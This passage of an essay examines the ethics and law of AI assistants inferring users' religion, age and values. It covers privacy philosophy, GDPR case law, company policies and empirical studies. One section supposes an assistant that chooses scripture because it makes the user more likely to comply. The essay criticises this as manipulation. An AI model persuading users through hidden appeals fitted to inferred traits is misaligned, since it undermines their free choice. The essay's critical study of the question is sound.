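Perhaps a company wrongs a user just by having its assistant conclude that she is Muslim, whatever it does next. Rima Basu defends a general version of this view in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019). Suppose a waiter believes, because of a diner's race, that the diner will tip badly. Local statistics support the belief, and the diner does tip badly. Basu holds that the waiter has still wronged him, because we owe it to one another not to form certain beliefs on the basis of race.

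Critics disagree about what is wrong with this view. Mark Schroeder, who has written with Basu on the subject, agrees that beliefs can wrong people, but argues in *When Beliefs Wrong* (2018) that they do so only when they are false and diminish the person. On his account, an accurate guess about the woman's religion can't wrong her. Mainz holds the more common view that having a thought, even a racist one, violates nobody's rights, though acting on it may. Others object that people can't choose what they believe and so can't have a duty to believe otherwise.

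Munch argues that privacy can sometimes require people to suspend judgment about one another, but he admits that his argument depends on controversial claims about how much control people have over their beliefs. This objection about choice is weaker for software than for people. Some models guess a user's identity where others don't, so developers evidently have some control over this. But it's unclear that anyone in the test case holds a belief, since no employee reads the conversation and a pattern of activations may not amount to believing something.

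Even someone who accepts Basu's view could find this guess acceptable, because correctly believing that she is a devout Muslim doesn't demean her. But she could reasonably resent it if the assistant concluded from her faith that her father would make the decision for her, even if that were true.

### Treating her as an individual

The assistant guessed that the woman is Muslim, and then guessed from this that she puts family duty before her career. Both guesses are right in the test case. The second guess shaped the advice, and it is the kind people usually have in mind when they complain of not being treated as individuals.

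Benjamin Eidelson explains that complaint in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). On his account, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, where that evidence is relevant and available, and not judging her choices in a way that belittles her ability to make them. Suppose the woman wrote to the assistant in March that she regretted never having lived anywhere else. If the assistant ignored that and relied on her religion, it gave more weight to a fact about a group than to what she had said about herself. By Eidelson's standard, this is a failing even if the advice turned out to suit her.

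Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is less suspicious of statistics. In *We Are All Different* (2011), he argues that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available, which can include facts about the groups they belong to. An adviser who deliberately ignored the woman's faith would have a less complete picture of her. So he doesn't object to using the guess as one piece of evidence among others.

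Under both accounts, the assistant should have considered the message from March. Both also seem to imply that the company has less excuse than, say, an insurer setting premiums for a million strangers. The woman is present, so the assistant can usually get better evidence by asking her.

#### Whether it is stereotyping

Erin Beeghly uses "stereotyping" in a neutral sense, for judging people by their group membership. A passenger who offers an old man a seat is stereotyping in this sense, and few would object. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), she considers the theory that stereotyping is wrong exactly when it fails to treat someone as an individual, and she rejects it under every interpretation of that phrase. If she is right, calling the assistant's second guess a stereotype doesn't show that it was wrong, and critics have to explain what was wrong with it in this case.

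One possible wrong appears only when we look beyond this woman, because a company builds a system that will treat similar users in similar ways. If the system infers "puts family first" from "Muslim" whenever it can, it will nudge many Muslim women towards turning down better jobs. Even if every guess is right and each woman likes her answer, together they could end up with lower earnings and fewer senior posts than if they had all seen the full range of options. No single user could detect this from her own conversation. The objection depends on the nudge having a real effect, which would need measuring.

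### What the answer does to her choice

The woman was pleased with an answer that didn't mention residential care, but she can't tell whether she would have preferred one that did. If she had read about a care home with a prayer room near the new job, she might have gone. Narrowing someone's options on the basis of a guess can deprive them of a choice they would have wanted, even when the guess about their values is correct, because people with firm values still find unexpected ways of meeting them.

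Every answer leaves something out, but moving an option down the page is different from removing it. If the assistant had opened with careers near her father and put residential care at the end, it would have tailored the answer to her and left the decision as open as before. So the objection applies to removing options, which tailoring doesn't require.

#### Control over how she presents herself

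The philosopher Andrei Marmor holds that the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to different people. Rumbold and Wilson use his account to explain their own view, though their argument doesn't depend on it. The woman may present herself as a believer at the mosque, a daughter at home and an engineer at work. Perhaps she came to the assistant as an engineer with a career decision to make. If so, the assistant took away her choice of how to present herself when it replied to her as a believer.

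Marmor says that people need only reasonable control over what others see in them, since nobody can control it fully. The loss in the test case is also slight, because the assistant doesn't keep the guess and the engineer never felt that it saw her differently. But she still lost some control, just as a person watched through a window loses privacy even if she never looks up. The loss would be greater if the assistant stored the guess and used it in every later conversation, because she could then never talk to it simply as an engineer.

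#### Persuasion fitted to the person

An assistant with information about the woman's beliefs can also predict which arguments are likely to persuade her. For example, it could end its answer with a Qur'an passage about honouring one's parents because users like her tend to follow advice that comes with scripture.

Friends and clergy appeal to people's convictions too, and we don't usually call it manipulation. Whether an appeal is manipulative depends on how the speaker chooses it. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person decides. An imam who reminds a woman of a verse thinks it gives her a good reason, and she can see who is speaking and why. A company that picks the same verse because it makes her more likely to comply isn't concerned with whether the reason is good. One way to tell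 the two apart is to ask whether the appeal would still work if the assistant told her why it was making it.

The persuasion objection gets stronger as guesses about the user become more accurate, because the better the company knows her, the more easily it can persuade her. Her ending up better off doesn't fully answer the objection either, because she may still want the decision to have been hers. In the original case, though, the assistant only described options that suited her values. The objection is a reason to watch what companies train assistants to achieve, but it doesn't show that every answer that fits the person is wrong.

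### The case for tailoring

If a colleague worked out that the woman is Muslim and booked a restaurant with good vegetarian food without explaining why, most people would call that tactful. They would find it clumsy if he announced his reasoning. Mainz argues that if inferences like this violated privacy, people would constantly be violating each other's rights. Rumbold and Wilson take this objection seriously, which is partly why they allow that infringing someone's right to privacy can be justified.

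Ignoring all cues also disadvantages some users more than others. An assistant that does this gives the woman its standard answer, which in the models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed would almost always have been secular and individualist. She would have to explain herself to get advice as good as a secular user would get by default.

Refusing to notice can even be dangerous, and nobody would want an assistant to overlook signs of despair in someone writing to it. In 2014 the charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that scanned people's public tweets for signs of distress, without telling or asking them, and alerted followers who had signed up. After protests the charity withdrew it within nine days, and Rumbold and Wilson count this sort of analysis as a violation of privacy. But an assistant can offer help directly to the person writing to it, without telling anyone else, so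 most of what was objectionable about Radar doesn't arise.

The assistant can often prevent the harm without guessing anyone's identity. If a user with diabetes says she is fasting from dawn to sunset, the fast itself makes her medicine risky, and a good adviser would mention the risk whatever her religion.

The comparison with the tactful colleague also has limits. She knows him, sees how he treats her and can correct him, but she can't see what an assistant would have told somebody else. The company also applies the same habits of guessing to millions of people. Munch and Mainz leave open that those who routinely exploit such inferences may have duties that ordinary people don't. Still, the colleague's example shows that silently adjusting to an inferred identity isn't always wrong, so the strongest version of the objection fails.

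#### A framework with three questions

Jin and colleagues try to give developers a way through these disputes. They suggest asking three questions about each use of implicit personalisation, one for each of three schools of moral philosophy:

1. Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one?
2. Does using this fact about the user break any law or regulation?
3. After public discussion, do people accept the practice, and have users been told about it and asked for their consent?

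On the first question, they want developers to consider long-term effects, effects on other people, and real benefit, as well as the user's immediate satisfaction. They classify their football example as good for the user, and giving worse essays to speakers of some dialects as bad. They classify agreeing with a user's false beliefs as mixed, because it satisfies the user but harms society. They also count it as a failure if a model doesn't tailor an answer when it should, so a developer can't pass by tailoring nothing.

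The woman's answer does well on satisfaction, less clearly on long-term benefit, and badly on consent, because nobody told her or asked her. Jin and colleagues don't say what to do when the questions give conflicting answers, and recommend discussing each case on its own. Their second question, which is meant to represent deontology, is also too narrow. Deontologists hold that people have duties to one another whatever the consequences, and most of those duties aren't laws, so a company could comply with every statute and still break a promise to its users.

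### Saying nothing

A waiter who recommends the fish doesn't have to explain why to each diner. Silence becomes a problem when it leads the other person to believe something false. Someone who asks for advice on a major decision will naturally assume that the adviser thought little of any option left out. The assistant left out residential care because of who it assumed the woman was, and she had no way of knowing that, so she came away with a mistaken idea about residential care.

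This complaint holds even though the assistant guessed correctly and she liked the answer. The assistant could easily have addressed it by writing, "I've focused on ways to stay near your father, but I can also go through residential care," which would have told her how the answer was slanted without mentioning her religion.

If the assistant had announced its guess by beginning "As a Muslim, you may feel", she could have corrected it if it was wrong, which would have limited the damage. But it would also have shown her religion on a screen that others might see. And if her complaint is that the company worked out something private, telling her doesn't undo that. Using her religion and denying it when she asked would be worse than either announcing the guess or keeping quiet about it, because the company would then be deceiving her about how it chose her advice.

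Suppose she finds out later, when a colleague with a similar dilemma shows her a much longer answer. She might be touched that the assistant understood what mattered to her, or she might be furious. But if the company wronged her, it did so before this discovery, when she made her decision without knowing what was missing. The discovery does give her a reason to doubt a year of other answers. Mainz suggests that people who withdraw consent to such inferences can expect a company to stop making them, but can't usually claim that the earlier ones violated their rights, since many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share. That seems too lenient toward the company when a user had no real chance to find out what it was inferring.

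An accurate and welcome guess about the user's religion removes the harm of bad advice and, on Schroeder's view, any wrong in the belief itself. The user can still complain if the company had reason to think she wanted her religion kept private, or if the assistant ignored what she had said about herself, hid options from her, or chose arguments for how well they would persuade her. The effect on Muslim women as a group also remains. Each of these objections depends on something the company could have done differently while still giving her an answer that suited a devout Muslim. It is therefore hard to maintain that tailoring to an inferred identity is always wrong in itself, but this does not give companies a general licence to do it.

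Her complaint is strongest if she had declined to say, for example by choosing "prefer not to answer" when the assistant once asked about her religion. Rumbold and Wilson would then regard a deliberate guess as an infringement of her privacy, because the company knew what she wanted. Mainz's principle implies that the guess violated no privacy right, since she later mentioned the prayers of her own accord. But her complaint doesn't depend on which of them is right about privacy, because the company offered her a choice and then behaved as if she had chosen differently. A correct guess doesn't excuse that. The assistant may still help her find a mosque for her father near the new job, because she told it that he goes to one.

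## Legal and company rules on inferred and remembered data

European law gives the woman with the job offer some rights over a correct guess about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies that offer services to people in the European Union, wherever they are based. It makes no exception for facts that a company inferred rather than collected.

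### When a guess counts as personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU Court of Justice takes "any" almost literally. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script, and the Court held that the examiner's comments were personal data about him even though they were opinions. By the same reasoning, "User is probably Muslim" becomes personal data about the woman once a company attaches it to her account, even if she is a Christian.

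Automatically inferring a user's attributes is "profiling" under Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which covers automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as her health or personal preferences. Profiling is legal if the company has a proper basis for it. The user can ask for a copy of the data the company holds on her, have errors corrected, and in some circumstances have the data deleted.

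Article 9(1) bars companies from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories are data revealing race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, gender and income are not on the list, so a guess that she is a well-paid woman of fifty gets only the ordinary protection.

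### Facts that data reveal indirectly

Article 9 could cover only plain statements ("I'm Muslim") or also facts from which somebody could deduce a person's religion. The Court ruled on this question in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner. The name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can usually deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

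Article 9 of the GDPR protects data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" sex life or health, and "concerning" might suggest a closer link between the data and the sensitive fact. The Court refused to draw that distinction. It noted that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive facts extra protection. Publishing the names therefore counted as processing special-category data. The argument is easier to make for religion than for sexual orientation, because Article 9 already uses "revealing" for religion.

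Two later judgments went further. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that the ban applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data about the customer. Customers sometimes buy medicine for somebody else, but the Court required only a probable link between the medicine and the customer.

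The woman's remark about Friday prayers reveals her father's religion and makes her own likely. On the Court's reading, her message looks like special-category data about both of them, even if the assistant infers nothing. She could consent for herself, but her father may never have heard of the assistant. Read strictly, the law would stop a company from processing a large share of ordinary messages, since people often write about their relatives' illnesses and marriages. Chatbot companies process such messages every day, so either they are routinely breaking the law or the rule has a limit that the Court hasn't yet stated.

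### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission came close to narrowing the rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. A draft that leaked in early November 2025 would have restricted Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the statement "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, while patterns such as visits to a health clinic would have lost it. As a possible consequence, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) described a courier company that notices from a work phone's location that an employee visits a clinic at lunchtime, infers an illness, and keeps the inference on file for promotion decisions.

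The Commission removed this change before publishing the proposal on 19 November (Marrache, 2025, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals To Reform Data And AI Laws*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved" by the removal (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The EU institutions have not yet agreed on the rest of the package. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That definition would have made little difference to the woman, because it depended on whether a company can identify the person, and a chatbot company can usually identify someone who is logged in. Parliament expects to settle its position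 in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, and the Court's reading of Article 9 stands until they finish.

Two proposals could still affect her. One would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of users' consent, when they use personal data to train or operate AI. In *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy campaign group noyb, Max Schrems calls the Council's version "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group writes that companies could use personal data with virtually no restrictions. The claim about restrictions seems too strong for sensitive facts, because a company that processes them needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legitimate interest.

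The other proposal would create such an exception. Marrache describes the Commission's version as covering both the development and the operation of AI systems, subject to safeguards, while White describes the Council's as covering AI training. If those summaries are exact, the Council's version would let a company leave stray mentions of religion in its training data. The Commission's might also let an assistant use her religion in its answer, depending on what the safeguards require.

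### California's version

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer", reflecting her preferences, characteristics or attitudes, among other things. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that consumers may see these inferences on request, including those a business generated itself. The business doesn't have to reveal its method.

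| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| When a guess is covered | It relates to an identifiable person | A business draws it to build a profile of a consumer |
| Political opinions | Sensitive | Not on the list of sensitive information |
| Immigration status | Not on the list | Sensitive |
| Using sensitive facts | Forbidden without an exception such as explicit consent | Allowed, but consumers can restrict it to what the service needs |
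| Whether the company's purpose matters | No, according to the Court | Yes |

The last row matters most for chatbots. In California, consumers' right to restrict the use of their sensitive information doesn't apply if the business collects or processes it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. As in Munch's account of privacy, what counts is whether the business is trying to find something out. This leaves implicit personalisation largely unregulated, because a company whose model only shifts its advice when somebody mentions prayers could say that the right doesn't apply.

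California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which doesn't obviously include what the business inferred about her. She might be able to delete her messages and still have trouble deleting the inferences drawn from them.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law regulates the data used to build a profile much more closely than the inferences drawn from it. People can have the original data corrected or deleted, but they have little recourse if a company draws an unreasonable conclusion from accurate data. This is partly because the EU's Court of Justice had held that data protection law isn't meant to check whether decisions are sound.

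They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why it is acceptable to draw inferences from this kind of data
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

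The proposed duty to justify inferences would let a person challenge one she thought unreasonable. The Court's later rulings on Article 9 widened protection for sensitive facts but didn't create this duty.

A chatbot company that wanted to infer religion to tailor career advice would have trouble with all three. It would have to defend treating remarks about a user's relatives as evidence about her. It would have to explain why religion is the relevant fact when it could ask her how much family duty matters to her. And it would need error rates, preferably for each group, since a model can be far less reliable for one group than another, as Zaman and Garimella's was for women.

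The proposal fits a lender better than a chatbot, though. A lender draws a definite conclusion about an applicant and makes a decision about her. A chatbot may never write down its guess about a user, and the user makes the decision herself, so the company could reasonably say it has no list of inferences to justify. That argument wouldn't work for stored memories, which are written sentences about the user that anyone with access can read and check.

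### What the companies promise

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", which is too general to settle whether a model may guess someone's religion. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

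OpenAI wants its models to infer some things about users. Its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Inferring that the woman takes her duties to her father seriously would fit this aim, but the aim doesn't clearly rule out inferring her religion as well.

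Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases like hers. The Model Spec sets out how the models should behave, but OpenAI admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's help page on memory as it stood on 23 January 2026. According to the page, ChatGPT may save details that could be useful later without the user asking, but OpenAI has trained it not to remember sensitive information unless the user explicitly asks. A leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions, which the paper also cites, lists race, religion and health as examples of sensitive information.

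Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has no comparable list. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what a user wants, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Claude should not help a business collect users' data without authorisation or illegally discriminate against users, even if the business instructs it to. The constitution warns against unfounded assumptions about one particular attribute, age.

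Google comes closest to a rule about guessing. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, an opt-in setting that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos, searches and viewing history. Google said that Gemini is meant to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss such data if the user brings it up. It also acknowledged that Gemini can make mistakes. For example, it might infer from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a man loves golf, when he really goes there because he loves his son. Google's remedy is for him to tell Gemini that he doesn't like golf. Gemini could similarly misjudge the religion of a woman who drives her father to prayers, but she may never find out that there is a mistake to correct.

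These promises cover different things. OpenAI's memory rule restricts what ChatGPT saves. But ChatGPT can now also draw on a user's past conversations, so it could work out her religion again each time without saving "User is Muslim". Google's promise covers that case, though "aims to" commits the company to very little.

### What ChatGPT actually stored

Dash and colleagues compared OpenAI's memory policy with data from real accounts. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their data through the GDPR right of access and donated it to the study. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a record. The researchers found 2,050 such records from 65 of the users and traced each one to the message that prompted it.

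Their best-known figure is that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a request. To find requests, they searched the user's preceding message for words like "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found them for only 84 entries. The words they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed a request made in Italian, for example. The true share is probably somewhat below 96%, but the search would have to have missed a great many requests for most of the memories to have been requested.

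They also report that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. That figure is far too low, because OpenAI attaches every memory to an account, which makes nearly all 2,050 entries personal data under Article 4(1), including "User likes Nirvana". The researchers gave GPT-4o the legal definitions and had it label the entries, and it seems to have labeled mainly those with names or other identifying details as personal data.

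About 144 entries (7%) contained special-category data, which is the finding most relevant to OpenAI's promise. Health was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. One entry recorded, in Italian, that the user has rheumatoid arthritis. Even if all 84 detected requests had been for sensitive facts, nobody would have asked for about 60 of the sensitive entries.

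That calculation depends on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average across the two legal categories, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. Because sensitive entries are rare, even a low error rate could distort the count. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one ordinary entry in twenty, it would produce nearly 100 false cases, most of the total. It may also have missed entries that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, which the Court would count. Some of the memories may also be older than the policy wording. The study is decent evidence that ChatGPT saved some sensitive facts unasked, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

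#### Stated or inferred

Other memories held details more intimate than those in any legal category of sensitive data. GPT-4o found psychological details in 52% of entries, mostly wishes and goals, and agreed with the human annotators on these 93% of the time. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Neither Article 9 nor OpenAI's list of sensitive facts clearly covers this fear, but an assistant that had stored it about the woman might encourage her to take the job or steer her away from it.

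According to the paper's abstract, 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. The 84% is actually the average share of a memory's words that appeared somewhere in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so a false memory could count as support for a later one. The overlap was 47% when each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. A few of the poor ratings arose because the facts came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. Still, roughly one memory in five seems to have been an inference. For example, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. That guess is harmless and probably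 right, but ChatGPT stored it in the same form as a fact the user had stated, so neither the user nor the model could later distinguish the two.

The study covers only these saved entries, not what ChatGPT infers when it draws directly on past conversations. In that case, the user may have no saved sentence to find and delete.

### Age, where companies are under pressure to guess

For most sensitive attributes, the safest course for a company is not to guess. Age is different because answers that suit adults can harm children. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and in September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Asking users their age works badly because a fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version has an obvious reason to lie, whereas users have little reason to lie about how much family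 duty matters to them.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI says a model estimates age from how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme dieting. When the system is unsure, it applies the teenage settings. OpenAI has kept revising those settings. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Model Spec on how models should relate to teenagers.

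Applying the teenage settings in doubtful cases means misclassifying more adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 adults (5%). A third of the users it flags are then adults. If OpenAI lowered the threshold to catch 98 of the minors, and the error rate for adults rose to 15%, the system would flag 135 adults, more than half of all the users flagged. These numbers are invented, but any system for identifying a small group within a large one has this problem. The mistakes probably wouldn't fall evenly either. An adult who keeps a student's hours, or mostly asks for help with coursework, may look younger than she is.

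Mistaking a child for an adult can do much more harm than mistaking an adult for a child. A misclassified adult loses some features and may find the assistant evasive about subjects she has every right to discuss. A child whom the system misses gets the adult version, perhaps during a crisis. That difference is a fair reason to accept many more misclassified adults than missed children, but it wouldn't justify using the age guess for anything else, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

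An adult can check in her account settings whether ChatGPT has applied the teenage restrictions. To remove them, she verifies her age through an outside company, Persona, by taking a selfie or, in some cases, showing an identity document. Telling the assistant "I'm 52" can't be enough, since a teenager could type the same thing. To correct a mistaken guess about her age, she therefore has to share an image of her face, which reveals more about her than her age does. Someone who uses ChatGPT to discuss a private matter anonymously may prefer to put up with the restrictions.

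A California law passed in 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 relies less on guessing. It requires companies that make operating systems to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up a device. An app can then request an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, without reading anyone's conversations. This depends on whoever sets up the device telling the truth, which a parent may be more likely to do than a teenager. But if an app has clear and convincing information of its own that the bracket is wrong, it must use that information instead, so a chatbot company that has already guessed a user's age might have to act on its guess.

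## Whether demographics or values better predict what a user wants

Companies have a special reason to estimate a user's age, but they would guess most other facts about a user to work out what the user wants. An assistant that guessed that the woman with the job offer was Muslim might then assume that she puts family duty first. That step depends on the dilemma's second premise, that an assistant can learn someone's values only from who she is. Researchers can test this premise by giving a model different descriptions of a person and checking which one best predicts her choices.

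### Measuring what a description is worth

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, ran a large test of this kind. They used datasets in which each person had rated several items, such as whether a comment was offensive, and had a model predict some of that person's ratings. The model received one of four things:

- no information about the person
- demographic facts
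- some of the person's other ratings
- a value profile, which a second model had written after reading those same ratings

The researchers trained a separate copy of Gemma 2, a small open model, for each kind of description and tested each copy on people who were not in the training data.

The model gives a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on a question is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The usable information in a description is

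average loss without the description − average loss with it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people split evenly on a yes/no question and the model's confidence always matches how often it is right. With a value profile, the model is 80% confident in each answer and right 80% of the time. Its log loss (base 2) is 0.32 bits when it is right and 2.32 bits when it is wrong, so its average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

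| Description (invented figures) | Correct predictions | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Value profile | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Past ratings | 85% | 0.610 | 0.390 |

In this example, the value profile preserves 0.278 / 0.390 = 71% of the usable information in the ratings it came from. Predictions from demographics are 60% correct, but demographics carry only a tenth as much information as the profile.

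Usable information can also be negative. If a stereotype made a model 80% sure of its answers but only half of them were right, its average loss would be 1.32, which is worse than guessing 50/50. Training largely prevents this by teaching the model to rely little on weak clues. An ordinary chatbot hasn't been trained on these ratings, so demographics could help it less than they helped Gemma.

### Past ratings, then values, then demographics

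The researchers used six datasets. The last column shows whether value profiles or demographics carried more usable information.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings | More informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 | Demographics |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hateful comments | 864 | 37,000 | Value profiles |
| DICES | Toxic content | 160 | 65,000 | Value profiles |
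| ValuePrism | Moral questions | 4,500 | 199,000 | No demographics to compare |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 | Value profiles |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 | Value profiles |

Past ratings were generally the best predictor, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Profiles written by smaller models were less useful and made no significant difference on DICES. Outside OpinionQA, the gain from demographics was generally too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, the best description of a user usually combined a value profile with demographics.

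The evidence for this ordering is weaker than the number of datasets, six, suggests. The results for Habermas-Likert and PRISM are noisy because those datasets are small, which is unfortunate because PRISM is the one about chatbots. In ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so its "raters" aren't people. That leaves three large datasets that compare profiles with demographics for real people. Profiles predicted better on two, both about offensive language, and worse on the third.

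The profiles also had an advantage because the model that wrote them had been shown the person's judgments of similar items. A typical profile from the toxicity data includes "High tolerance for offensive language", which is close to a summary of those ratings, so it naturally predicts further ratings of offensive language better than age does. It would be little help with an unrelated question, such as whether the same person should move away from her father.

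A much smaller study, *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that past behaviour helps predict a person's choices. Five people read 50 comments on a Dutch energy plan and marked which values each one expressed. Their agreement was hardly better than chance. A small Llama model predicted each person's choices with an average F1 of 0.22 when given no information about that person, and 0.35 when given their labels for the sentiment, emotion, arguments and topic of ten comments. But one of those ten was always the comment in question, and an assistant would rarely have such direct evidence. The study also didn't test demographics.

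#### The exception for politics

Demographics predicted answers better than value profiles on OpinionQA because they included political affiliation, which strongly predicts answers on a political survey. Whether this counts as a win for demographics is debatable. People choose a party largely because of what they believe, so a party label is also a short value profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who compared demographic and value descriptions as a basis for personal advice, also classed political affiliation as demographic.

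Religion can likewise be a matter of birth and family, a set of convictions, or both. If the woman's religion predicted what she wanted, her beliefs might be the reason, and someone who shared her background but not her beliefs might want something else.

#### Why a real group difference can predict so little

Demographic groups differ on average in what they want from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region were most consistently associated with people's preferences. Men were less likely than women to ask for a cluster of qualities labelled "Helpful, Friendship & Love". The coefficient was −0.125, or about 12 percentage points if it comes from a linear model.

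Suppose that 40% of women and 28% of men ask for a warm tone. A large survey would easily detect that difference, but an assistant that used a warm tone with every woman would be wrong about 60% of them. If half the users are women, knowing a user's gender provides only about 0.01 bits of information about whether they want a warm tone, even less than the demographics in the invented table. The difference can therefore matter to a sociologist even though a developer is right to ignore it.

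### Sorting people by how they answer

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people without using demographics. They drew 100 value profiles at random, then searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person got the profile in it that suited them best. People who shared a profile formed a group.

Sorting people into two groups, one that tolerated offensive language and one that was sensitive to possible harm, preserved 60% of the usable information in their toxicity ratings. For US opinions, two groups preserved 51%. On both datasets, eight groups predicted about as well as a separate profile for each person. On the other two large datasets, which covered hate speech and moral questions, groups preserved at least 20%, so disagreement was harder to sort into a few types.

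These groups were also better predictors than the best single demographic category. Two groups predicted toxicity ratings better than raters' countries did. Four groups predicted hate-speech ratings better than religiosity did. Four groups also predicted US opinions better than political ideology did, even though the full set of demographic facts beat individual profiles on those political questions.

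How closely the groups matched demographics depended on the subject. In the toxicity data, with four groups, people of every demographic background were spread almost evenly across them, so an assistant that chose someone's group from her age or ethnicity would have been guessing almost at random. In the US opinion data, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the model that wrote the profiles had received no demographic information.

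### Predicting views on a subject the model has not seen

The woman's assistant has a year of recipes and spreadsheets but may never have seen her weigh a career against a parent. It would have to infer her priorities from what it knows about the rest of her life. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *ExpertIVS*. They used data from 480 people in 12 countries who had answered the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire on subjects such as family, religion, migration and politics. A model acting as 14 kinds of expert turned each person's answers into short narratives, one on demographics and 13 on values. Another model then read the narratives and filled in the questionnaire as that person.

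When the model had all the narratives about a person, its answers matched that person's 90.78% of the time, compared with 90.54% without the demographic narrative. Demographics therefore added almost nothing once the model had the values. However, the test was easy, because the narratives summarised the answers the model had to reproduce. The scoring was also lenient. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, all answers from 7 to 10 counted as the same.

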